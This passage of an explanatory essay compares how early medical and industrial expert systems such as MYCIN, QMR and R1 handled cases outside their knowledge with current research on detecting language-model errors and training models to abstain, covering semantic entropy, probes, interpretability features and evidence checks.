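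The strict policy works best where formal rules settle nearly everything. AlphaGeometry2, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, pairs a language model that suggests constructions with a symbolic program that derives their consequences. If the symbolic program cannot complete a proof, the system gives no proof, however plausible the suggestions were. It solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024. Its formal language could express only 88% of those problems, even after its developers had extended it from 66%. Medicine has no comparable set of axioms that determines what is wrong with a patient.

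### Moving the boundary

Broader knowledge is very useful because fewer cases fall outside what the system covers. It can also make the system's limits harder for users to see. A doctor could learn in a minute that MYCIN dealt with certain bacterial infections, but nobody could have guessed from a description of Cyc that it could rank the planets by size but had no figure for the size of any of them.

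Some kinds of general knowledge extend a program's coverage and also help it recognise cases outside that coverage. A program with an outline of medicine but no virology could recognise that a fever might come from a virus and that its own rules don't cover viruses. It could then send the patient to someone else, as in McCarthy's example of Dr. Smith. MYCIN might have needed only a few hundred such facts, far fewer than Cyc's million frames, to catch many of its out-of-scope cases.

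An outline doesn't help with a disease that nobody has identified. Before doctors knew about *Legionella*, no encyclopedia or specialist could have named it. But a doctor could still notice that a patient with pneumonia was getting worse on a drug that should have worked, and that the laboratory had grown nothing, and infer that the cause was unusual. This depends on predicting what should happen next, the first item on McCarthy's list. MYCIN did not predict how a patient would respond, so it had nothing to compare with what actually happened.

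## Who was expected to notice when the system was wrong?

Unlike a doctor, MYCIN could not start to doubt a diagnosis when the patient got worse, so its builders left this to the doctor. Later designers gave the doctor a more active part in the decision, but they still relied on someone outside the program to notice a case it was not built for.

### A knowledgeable and careful user

MYCIN copied the way a specialist advises a colleague. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, this consultation model "assumes a cooperative and knowledgeable user". The builders kept typing mistakes from wrecking a session, but they could not stop users from entering medically impossible facts. They thought the program was robust enough to be helpful if users took care to give medically correct answers.

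This assumption conflicted with the program's purpose. Doctors in a teaching hospital like Stanford's needed less help with antibiotics, or did not want it, so the builders ended up designing mainly for doctors outside universities, whom they rarely met. Those doctors knew less about the subject, so they had more to gain from a specialist's advice but were less likely to recognise when it was bad. An infectious-disease specialist could have caught many of MYCIN's mistakes but had little reason to consult it.

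The doctor was also legally responsible. MYCIN's builders noted that a doctor who did not understand the possible causes of an illness and the alternative treatments might be negligent, and they saw this as a strong reason for the program to explain itself. The doctors they surveyed in 1980 rated an advice-giving program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement. But MYCIN could explain only the rules it had, so a doctor could read every explanation and still be responsible for an error caused by a missing rule.

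### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders had meant to test it on hospital wards. By 1978 the program worked and a trial would have taken little extra effort. But *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the builders' retrospective, explains that they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice.

Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, whatever studies of their prescribing had found. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 to 60 minutes, and telephoning a specialist was easier. The project was also losing two of its infectious-disease experts, money for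 extending the medical knowledge was hard to find, and the team preferred to fix the program's weaknesses in a new system.

The builders had started with what they called the "better mousetrap" theory, that people would adopt a program if it solved an important problem well. They later called this theory naive. Their nine-stage plan for developing expert systems already had separate stages for testing performance (stage four) and acceptability to users (stage five).

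*The Problem of Evaluation* draws a doubtful conclusion from this order. It says that if a system performs at expert level in stage four and users then reject it in stage five, builders can assume the cause is something other than the quality of its advice, such as the dialogue or the equipment. That follows only if the test cases resemble the patients on the ward. If doctors had stopped using MYCIN because it advised badly on feverish patients who turned out not to have bacterial infections, builders who followed this reasoning would have looked for the fault in the dialogue or the equipment instead of the advice.

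MYCIN never went into use, so nobody found out how well its intended users would have caught its errors. Catching them would also have become harder every year. Within five years of the team's decision to stop, drug companies had introduced the "third-generation" cephalosporins, which had low toxicity and worked against a wide range of bacteria. These drugs changed the choice of antibiotic for several common problems, and a doctor using the old MYCIN would have had to learn about them elsewhere.

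### Letting the doctor go first

Perry Miller reversed the order of the consultation in ATTENDING, an anaesthesia program. The anaesthetist entered a plan for the patient, and the program commented on it. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Miller argued that this approach had social, medical and legal advantages over programs that in effect tried to tell doctors how to practise. At the time, teachers were using ATTENDING experimentally with trainee anaesthetists.

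*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994), a proposal for a similar program for treating severe injuries, describes how ATTENDING worked. ATTENDING stored an anaesthetist's choices as a network of decisions and smaller decisions within them, linked to entries on what each medical problem meant for the anaesthetic. It used both to assess the risks of the proposed plan, looked for safer alternatives, and wrote a few paragraphs of comment. Miller chose this design because anaesthetists often have several acceptable ways to treat a patient, and a program that insists on one will annoy people who have good reasons for choosing another.

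Doctors in the oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN, the Stanford program for cancer chemotherapy, in May 1981. The program recommended a dose, which they could change, but at first they had to justify even small changes. A doctor might have altered a dose slightly only because a different size of pill was more convenient for the patient. The team learned from these users and asked its cancer specialists how much each drug's dose could vary without mattering. The program then stopped requiring reasons for changes within that range.

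They then adapted ONCOCIN to critique the doctor's plan. As Gertner describes it, the program still worked out its own treatment but did not show it at first. It waited for the doctor's plan, compared the two step by step, and listed only the significant differences. The doctor could then ask for the reasons behind any difference.

There was a good case for this arrangement, because doctors make mistakes with familiar problems too. Expert judges reviewed the care of 97 injured patients and rated the treatment they had received as unacceptable in 14 cases. The judges found only 4 unacceptable plans among those produced by TraumAID, the program Gertner was working on. A critic with TraumAID's knowledge might have caught some of the doctors' errors without interrupting them over their other decisions.

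A critic is less useful for cases outside its knowledge. Suppose a version of MYCIN critiques treatments for pneumonia but has no information about *Legionella*. If the doctor suspects Legionnaires' disease and proposes a drug for it, the program may flag the drug as a poor choice for the bacteria on its list. The doctor can tell from this objection that the program does not cover the disease, and can ignore the objection. But if the doctor has not thought of Legionnaires' disease either, the doctor's plan and the program's will both be for ordinary pneumonia, and the program will raise no objection. The doctor may then feel more confident because the program seems to have provided a second opinion.

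When a program raises no objection, it may therefore have checked the plan and found it sound, or it may have no relevant knowledge. A certainty factor of 0 is ambiguous in the same way. ATTENDING made the ambiguity worse by confirming the decisions it found acceptable. If a patient had a condition missing from its knowledge base, it could have approved a drug that the condition made dangerous.

Evidence from Hypercritic, a later critiquing system, suggests that an objection from such a system was more informative than the absence of one. Johan van der Lei built Hypercritic to review the treatment of high blood pressure in computerised medical records, and compared its comments with those of eight physicians on the same records. The physicians tended to agree with Hypercritic's comments, but it made fewer than they did, and in several areas it missed problems they had raised.

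ONCOCIN had a better safeguard against out-of-scope patients, though it came from the way the clinic was organised and not from the critiquing. The program advised only on patients enrolled in particular experimental treatment plans. Each morning it printed a summary sheet for every enrolled patient with an appointment that day, and a data manager kept the records up to date. Staff could therefore check a list to see whether a patient was within the program's scope. MYCIN could not have such a list, because a doctor with a feverish patient did not yet know what was wrong. Even with ONCOCIN, an enrolled patient could arrive with a new, unrelated illness, and the doctor would still have to recognise it.

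### The attack on the "Greek Oracle"

The team behind INTERNIST-1 also came to think that the consultation model gave the doctor too small a part. In 1990 Randolph Miller (not Perry Miller), who had led the program's evaluation, published *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* with Fred Masarie. The oracle is a program that receives the facts of a case from a puzzled doctor, who then waits for its answer. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* reports that Miller and Masarie wanted to replace this model with a much more interactive one under the user's control, and that they redesigned INTERNIST-1 as QMR with this in mind.

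A doctor could still ask QMR for a list of diagnoses, but could also look things up in its knowledge base, such as the findings expected in a particular disease or the diseases that would explain two puzzling findings together. The doctor decided which questions to ask and which suggestions to pursue.

There were strong reasons to rely on the doctor to notice the system's mistakes. The doctor had examined the patient and knew many things that nobody had typed into the computer. Many diseases were missing from the knowledge base, but a doctor who suspected one of them could find that out in seconds by browsing.

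But a doctor who did not suspect the disease would have no reason to look it up. Under the consultation model, the doctor had to notice that the program's answer did not fit the patient. With a critiquing program, the doctor had to think of the right disease before the program commented. With QMR, the doctor had to think of the right question. Miller and Masarie gave users better tools for detecting an out-of-scope case, but users still had to detect it themselves. The 1994 comparison of QMR with three rivals found that most of the diagnoses these programs suggested were irrelevant, which made the task laborious.

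### R1 on the factory floor

People could detect errors more easily in R1, later called XCON, one of the best-known industrial systems. R1 checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX-11 computers, which typically had about 90 components, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. It worked out what to add or substitute to make each order complete and consistent, then drew diagrams showing how the parts fitted together. Digital's manufacturing division began using it regularly in January 1980.

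By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university teaching notes. If the accuracy figure refers to whole orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of them contained a mistake.

Digital could tolerate this because people handled the order after R1 did. Technicians assembled the computer from R1's diagrams, and they would usually find out if a cable was too short or a cabinet had no room for a part. A doctor gets much less clear feedback, since some patients recover on the wrong antibiotic and others die on the right one. The limits of R1's knowledge were also easier to find, because customers ordered parts from Digital's own catalogue and staff could check whether the program had a description of each one.

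Noticing the errors was useful only if somebody then corrected the program, and this became a large job. R1 had about 750 rules when Digital received it, and the company soon found that it could not just keep running the university's design unchanged. Digital kept bringing out new products, and each could require new rules or changes to old ones. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that the program had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

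R1's accuracy therefore depended partly on the people who maintained it. If they had left, as MYCIN's medical experts did, R1 would have kept producing diagrams from increasingly outdated rules.

### Repairs that users do not notice

In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that users constantly make up for what a machine lacks. They do this so easily that they do not notice, and then credit the machine with knowledge they supplied themselves.

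Collins used pocket calculators as an example. If you divide 7 by 11 on a cheap calculator and multiply the result by 11, it may display 6.9999996, which you will read as 7. If you convert a height of 5 feet 9 inches into centimetres, it will display 175.26, and you will probably say 175, because nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. You would say that the calculator had worked out the height, although you were the one who knew how precise a height should be. On this view, a machine can seem to know enough for a job as long as its users have the knowledge it lacks.

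McCarthy's cholera case fits this account well. A doctor who replaced the patient's fluids as a matter of routine might later remember MYCIN's advice as good. The patient would have survived because of a treatment the program never mentioned.

Users also compensated for the program's limits before it gave any advice. They decided that a patient might have an infection, translated the case into MYCIN's vocabulary, and left out answers that made no medical sense. Users without medical training ran into bugs like the one with amniotic fluid, but doctors were less likely to, because such an answer would not occur to them.

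But repairs cannot explain all of MYCIN's success. In the blinded meningitis test, the evaluators judged its prescriptions as written, so they could not add anything to the treatment. The medical student had the same case summaries but scored much lower, so the knowledge in the rules must have accounted for much of the difference. Collins's account better explains why the program might have seemed to have common sense as well as knowledge of antibiotics.

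The account also implies that users can correct only the mistakes they recognise. A doctor could therefore make up for the cholera advice, but could not make up for the missing *Legionella* without having heard of the disease it causes.

### Do doctors catch a language model's errors?

People who use language models are in a similar position, and are usually warned to check the answers. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease on their own, then reconsidered them after reading a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. The researchers told the physicians that the suggestions might be incomplete or incorrect, but barred them from looking anything up until they had finished. A physician could therefore reject a wrong suggestion only if they already knew enough about the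 disease or the others it resembled.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained in using AI would catch errors that researchers had planted. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

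Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice, compared with 76.1% with flawed advice.

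These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the share of correct leading diagnoses in those cases must have fallen by about 29 points, to around 62%. By this rough estimate, doctors given wrong advice still reached the right diagnosis in most of these cases, but they missed it about four times as often as doctors given sound advice.

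The trial had no group working without the model, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. A doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation but found the case too difficult would have lowered the score without being misled. The error rate was also artificial. Doctors who find mistakes in half of the difficult cases they check have good reason to keep checking, but they might become less careful with a newer model that is nearly always right.

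## How can a language model tell that it does not know?

MYCIN's builders wrote down very little about its limits, and nobody writes such knowledge into a language model. But some of the numbers a language model computes while producing an answer help predict whether the answer will be right. Researchers have tried four main signals: the probability of the answer's words, the confidence the model states, the agreement among repeated answers, and the activity inside the network. All four detect wild guesses much better than they detect false answers that the model gives consistently.

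### The probability of the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. An answer seems safer to trust when its tokens had high probabilities. The model calculates these probabilities anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation, as long as the company running the model makes them available.

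*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the probabilities from three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated. The answer was a "relatively emphatic no". One general difficulty is that a model assigns probability to a particular wording, not to the claim it expresses. A model may strongly favour George Washington as the first US president but split the probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and a longer phrase.

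Most current work on this question starts from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They avoided the wording problem by labelling the possible answers with letters, so that each answer was a single token. In this format, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (numbers set during training), was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones.

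The researchers then replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, including when they gave it five worked examples. This resembles Pathfinder's difficulty with unlisted diseases. The model was good at dividing probability among the listed answers but poor at recognising that the right answer was missing.

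Later training can also distort the probabilities. Developers usually train a model further on human ratings of its responses, and the models that Kadavath and colleagues studied looked badly calibrated after this step. Flattening all the probabilities by the same amount largely fixed this on three tests, but the researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this simple correction could not fix.

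### Asking the model how confident it is

A developer can also ask the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". This takes one more short query. Without worked examples, the probability was usually close to 50% and not very informative. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped on short questions.

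An even simpler method is to have the model state its confidence in words, which works even when the company hides the probabilities. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to answer questions and then say whether it was sure. They counted "unsure" as an abstention and scored the model's abstentions from 0 to 100. A high score required the model to abstain on most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and on few others. It scored 46 on trivia, 18 on questions people had typed into a search engine, and 18 on science exam questions. After a standard form of abstention training, it scored 72, 78 and 58.

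Both methods use the same network to produce the answer and to check it. If the model learned something false from its training text, it is likely to rely on the same falsehood when it judges the answer. It can therefore state high confidence when it does not know the correct answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the model learned to predict a two-thirds chance of success. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen question it can answer than to one it cannot. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The largest model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions. It was only 0.61 on LAMBADA, an unfamiliar task that involves completing a passage from a story, because the model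 erred towards caution and predicted a low chance of success on nearly every question. When the researchers added LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training, the AUROC on LAMBADA rose to 0.85.

The 2022 work mostly treated wrong answers as one group. Later researchers grouped these answers by how the model produced them, and began altering the network's internal activity to see what changed.

### Asking the same question ten times

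If a model is guessing, it will probably guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that also deals with the wording problem. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If a share p of the answers falls in each group, the semantic entropy is

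H = -Σ p log₂ p

A higher value means more disagreement. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, plus the work of comparing their meanings.

Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. (The names come from an illustration in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025).) The first question is where Brenda Johnston was born, and the model has learned nothing about her. It answers Portland four times, Denver three times, Salem twice and Boise once. The entropy of these answers is about 1.85, so a system with a threshold of 1 would abstain.

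The second question is where Barack Obama was born. The model answers "Chicago", "Chicago, Illinois" or "He was born in Chicago", and all ten answers mean the same thing. There is one group with p = 1, so the entropy is 0 and the system answers with full confidence. Obama was born in Honolulu, but "Obama" and "Chicago" appear together so often in the training data that the model gives the wrong city every time. Ten correct answers would also have an entropy of 0, so no entropy threshold could reject this answer without rejecting those too.

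The ten samples all come from one network with one training history, so they are no more independent than the television and newspaper reports that repeated one interview about Chernobyl.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit, saying they aimed to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary. Others have since recommended the method more broadly. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it as ready to use as a safety gate in clinical work. It would be useful for catching guesses, but a doctor could not treat low entropy as confirmation that an answer is correct.

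Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's standard answer. They then tested how well several methods separated correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
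|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Of the first three methods, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples, but it did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

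The last row of the table suggests that using a second model could be a partial remedy, because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first one's answer, and combined readings from both. This requires running another model, and it would not help with a mistake that both had learned.

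### Reading the activity inside the network

A network processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is right. A trained probe takes little compute to run, but training one requires questions with known answers and access to the network's internals, which most companies do not give to outsiders.

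Probes did best in the table, but they too were worse at detecting self-consistent errors. Experiments by Cheang and colleagues help explain why. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 sentences and examined the 8,787 wrong answers. For each one, they blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They classed 1,406 errors as associations, such as "Chicago" for Obama, because the block changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. The other errors, such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, depended much less on the name.

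Existing detection methods separated the second group from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but they managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for the associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. Part of the similarity between associations and correct answers comes from their sorting method, which classes errors as associations when they depend on the name. But they found the same similarity when they disturbed parts of the process that the sorting had not used.

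The type of error also varied with how well known the subject was. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, 94% of answers were errors with little connection to the name and 1% were false associations. Among those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so false associations made up nearly a third of the errors. A detector tested mainly on obscure people will look better than it would on well-known people, whom users may ask about more often.

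### What happens when a name is familiar

A probe shows that some activity in the model correlates with errors, but not that the model uses that activity to decide whether to answer. To test this, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones, across all four types. The second was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active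 more often on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

The researchers then asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown items. It declined to answer some of them without intervention, and almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature. With that feature strengthened, it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also forceful, at about twice the normal strength of all the activity in that layer.

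There was also a plausible mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the network, which normally retrieve facts about the name, attend to it less. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, before its chat training, which suggests that training the model to decline questions used a signal that was already there.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question, unless features for familiar names suppress it. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan played basketball but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

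MYCIN had no comparable familiarity signal. Such a signal could roughly indicate how much a system has learned about a subject, which lack-of-knowledge inference needs. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the default refusal. The model declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher. The mechanism therefore works best for unfamiliar subjects and can fail when the model lacks a particular fact about a familiar one.

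The account is also incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Some questions have no available answer even when every name in them is familiar. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied why models answer such questions anyway in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They tested ten models from five families on questions with no definitive answer, questions about passages that did not contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing.

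Before writing its first token, a model scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

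The team then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, while applying pressure first to open every gate and then to close them all. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted the pressure, and a median of 5.2% of components met this test. Those that pushed towards answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that pushed towards abstaining came later, often too late to reverse the accumulated push towards answering.

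Interventions supported this picture, with some complications:

- Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut false answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%.
- Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. False answers rose to 42% and needless abstentions fell to 21%.
- Removing the abstaining components switched 17% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and 8% the other way.
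- Removing the answering components also switched many more decisions towards answering (32%) than towards abstaining (3%), and made the models much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

The first two results show the same trade-off that a designer makes by moving a threshold. The last result is harder to reconcile with the idea that one group of components simply promotes answering and the other suppresses it, because the "answering" components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question can be answered at all.

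Nguyen and colleagues did better by training a small classifier on each component's contribution instead of amplifying the components. They used it to decide when the model should abstain. Correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81%, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The models were therefore not using all the information they had. The classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy on the same questions.

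All the models were small by 2026 standards, with at most 14 billion parameters in the main study and 35 billion in a follow-up. The study also covered only unanswerable questions. The question of where Obama was born is answerable, so these results do not show that the classifier would catch the wrong answer "Chicago".

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain, so that it needs no separate detector. A basic version, called R-Tuning, works as follows:

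1. Ask the model a large set of questions whose answers are already available.
2. Label each question "known" if the model answers correctly and "unknown" if it does not.
3. Keep the correct answer as the target for the known questions, and replace the target for the unknown ones with "I don't know".
4. Train the model on these targets.
5. Test it on new questions, counting how many wrong answers it now avoids and how many correct answers it has lost.

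The last count matters because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer nearly every question. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank questions and tested it on other kinds. The share of trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% before training to 26.3% after R-Tuning. On science exam questions, the share fell from 65.3% to 14.6%.

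Their alternative gave the model more detailed feedback. For each question, the model wrote ten answers and marked each one "sure" or "unsure". The training software grouped the answers by meaning and rewarded "sure" for answers in a group of five or more and "unsure" for the rest. It rewarded correct answers separately. With this method the model kept 61.7% on trivia and 52.4% on science, and its abstentions matched its original errors better than R-Tuning's did.

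But this method measures confidence by agreement, so it has the same weakness as repeated sampling. If all ten answers are "Chicago" and the answer is wrong, the model still gets the confidence reward for marking them "sure". It misses only the reward for being correct, so training encourages it to change the answer but not to mark it as unsure.

R-Tuning can also mislabel a question as known when the model answers correctly by luck. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking for a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picked at random would be right about three times in four, and training would then treat the question as mostly known. An and colleagues reduced this noise by training a probe to separate known from unknown questions, then keeping only the quarter of the training questions that the probe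 classified most clearly. Their score out of 100, which combines success at answering and at abstaining, rose modestly on trivia, from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for the newer Qwen3 8B.

The choice of training questions may matter more, because a model that has learned to decline on one kind of question may misjudge when to decline on another. R-Tuning scored 77 out of 100 for answering known trivia questions when An and colleagues trained on trivia, but 48 in the 2025 study, which trained the same model on fill-in-the-blank questions. The comparison is rough because the two studies judged correctness differently, but it fits what Kadavath and colleagues found with LAMBADA.

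Training also cannot easily teach a model a distinction that its network barely represents. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions that had led to unconnected guesses, it refused 82% of such questions in testing. When they did the same with questions that had led to false associations, it refused only 33%.

### Comparing the answer with supplied evidence

Many systems now give a model documents to answer from, which makes it possible to test whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's training. Suppose a user asks who runs Procter & Gamble and the documents discuss only its products. The model may still give a name it learned in training, which could be out of date.

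*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests whether the documents support a model's answer. The program replaces every person, organisation, place and date in the question and the documents with an invented one of the same type, and leaves everything else unchanged. It does this three times, with different replacements each time. If the documents support the answer, each new answer should contain the matching replacement, which the program can translate back. If fewer than two of the three translated answers agree with the original, the system abstains.

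In a test with GPT-5.1 on questions whose documents did not justify an answer, the model abstained on 5.1% of them alone and 70.1% with the check. On HotpotQA, a set of answerable questions that require combining several documents, the model with the check abstained on only 0.3%, and accuracy stayed at about 93%. A rival method, which scores whether the documents contain enough information, did about as well on the first set, abstaining on 70.7%. But on another set of answerable questions it abstained half the time, and accuracy fell from 91% to 45%.

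The check needs three extra answers for every question, and it works better for questions about named things than for others. It also tests only whether an answer follows from the documents. If a document falsely states that Obama was born in Chicago, the invented city will replace Chicago in every version, and the false answer will pass. MYCIN had the same problem when a user entered false information.

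### Agents that state what they cannot do

In larger systems, one model may pass a request to another that specialises in part of the work. The specialist then has to recognise an out-of-scope request and return the reason it cannot proceed. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify. A coordinating model sends requests to smaller models that select groups of customers or analyse sales. The researchers trained the smaller models to return one of four reasons for declining: the request is ambiguous, it lacks necessary information, it needs something the specialist cannot do, or it belongs with a different specialist.

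One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, but the system did not allow searches by sex or age. The original specialist searched customers' tags for the words "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant said there were no such customers. The retrained specialist reported this limit, and the assistant explained it to the merchant and suggested other criteria.

The share of requests that the specialists handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. When the model's instructions listed the four reasons but the model had no training, the share was only 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement was in selecting customers, where the right response to almost a quarter of requests was to abstain. In sales analysis, where this was true of fewer than 2% of requests, the share stayed at about 75%. Human experts reviewed 2,000 requests from June 2026. They judged that 93% of the abstentions were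 right, but that the specialists had declined only 70% of the requests they should have.

Training was also much cheaper than checking every request with another model. Xie and colleagues put the one-time cost of training at $3,293, compared with about $90,000 a month for a single checking model at ten million requests.

This task is easier than medicine in one important way, because Shopify's engineers had a list of the searches each specialist could run. People could use it to label out-of-scope requests with reasonable confidence, then train the model on those labels. Digital's catalogue gave R1's users a similar advantage. A model that answers general medical questions has no such list of what it learned from its training text.

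## How often do language models answer when they should not, and why?

Language models still answer many questions they should decline. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of such questions they answered ranged from a few per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the model, the wording of the question and the kind of knowledge that was missing. The best-known explanation is that most tests, and some of the training, reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

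Unlike the evaluations of MYCIN, three of these tests include questions with no good answer. A fourth uses ordinary factual questions hard enough to expose gaps in what a model has learned.

### Questions with something missing

Suppose a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a language model how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model cannot calculate the dose, however much it knows about dogs. Kirichenko and colleagues use this example to introduce AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions.

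They considered 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made the other three from standard maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. The questions a model should decline fall into six overlapping groups:

- Nobody has established the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
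- The background information lacks a necessary detail, as with the dog.
- It is unclear what the user is asking for.

Only the third group involves a gap in the model's own knowledge. In the others, the question is flawed or nobody knows the answer, so a well-informed person would decline too. One such flaw is a false premise, as in McCarthy's example of amniotic fluid from a male patient.

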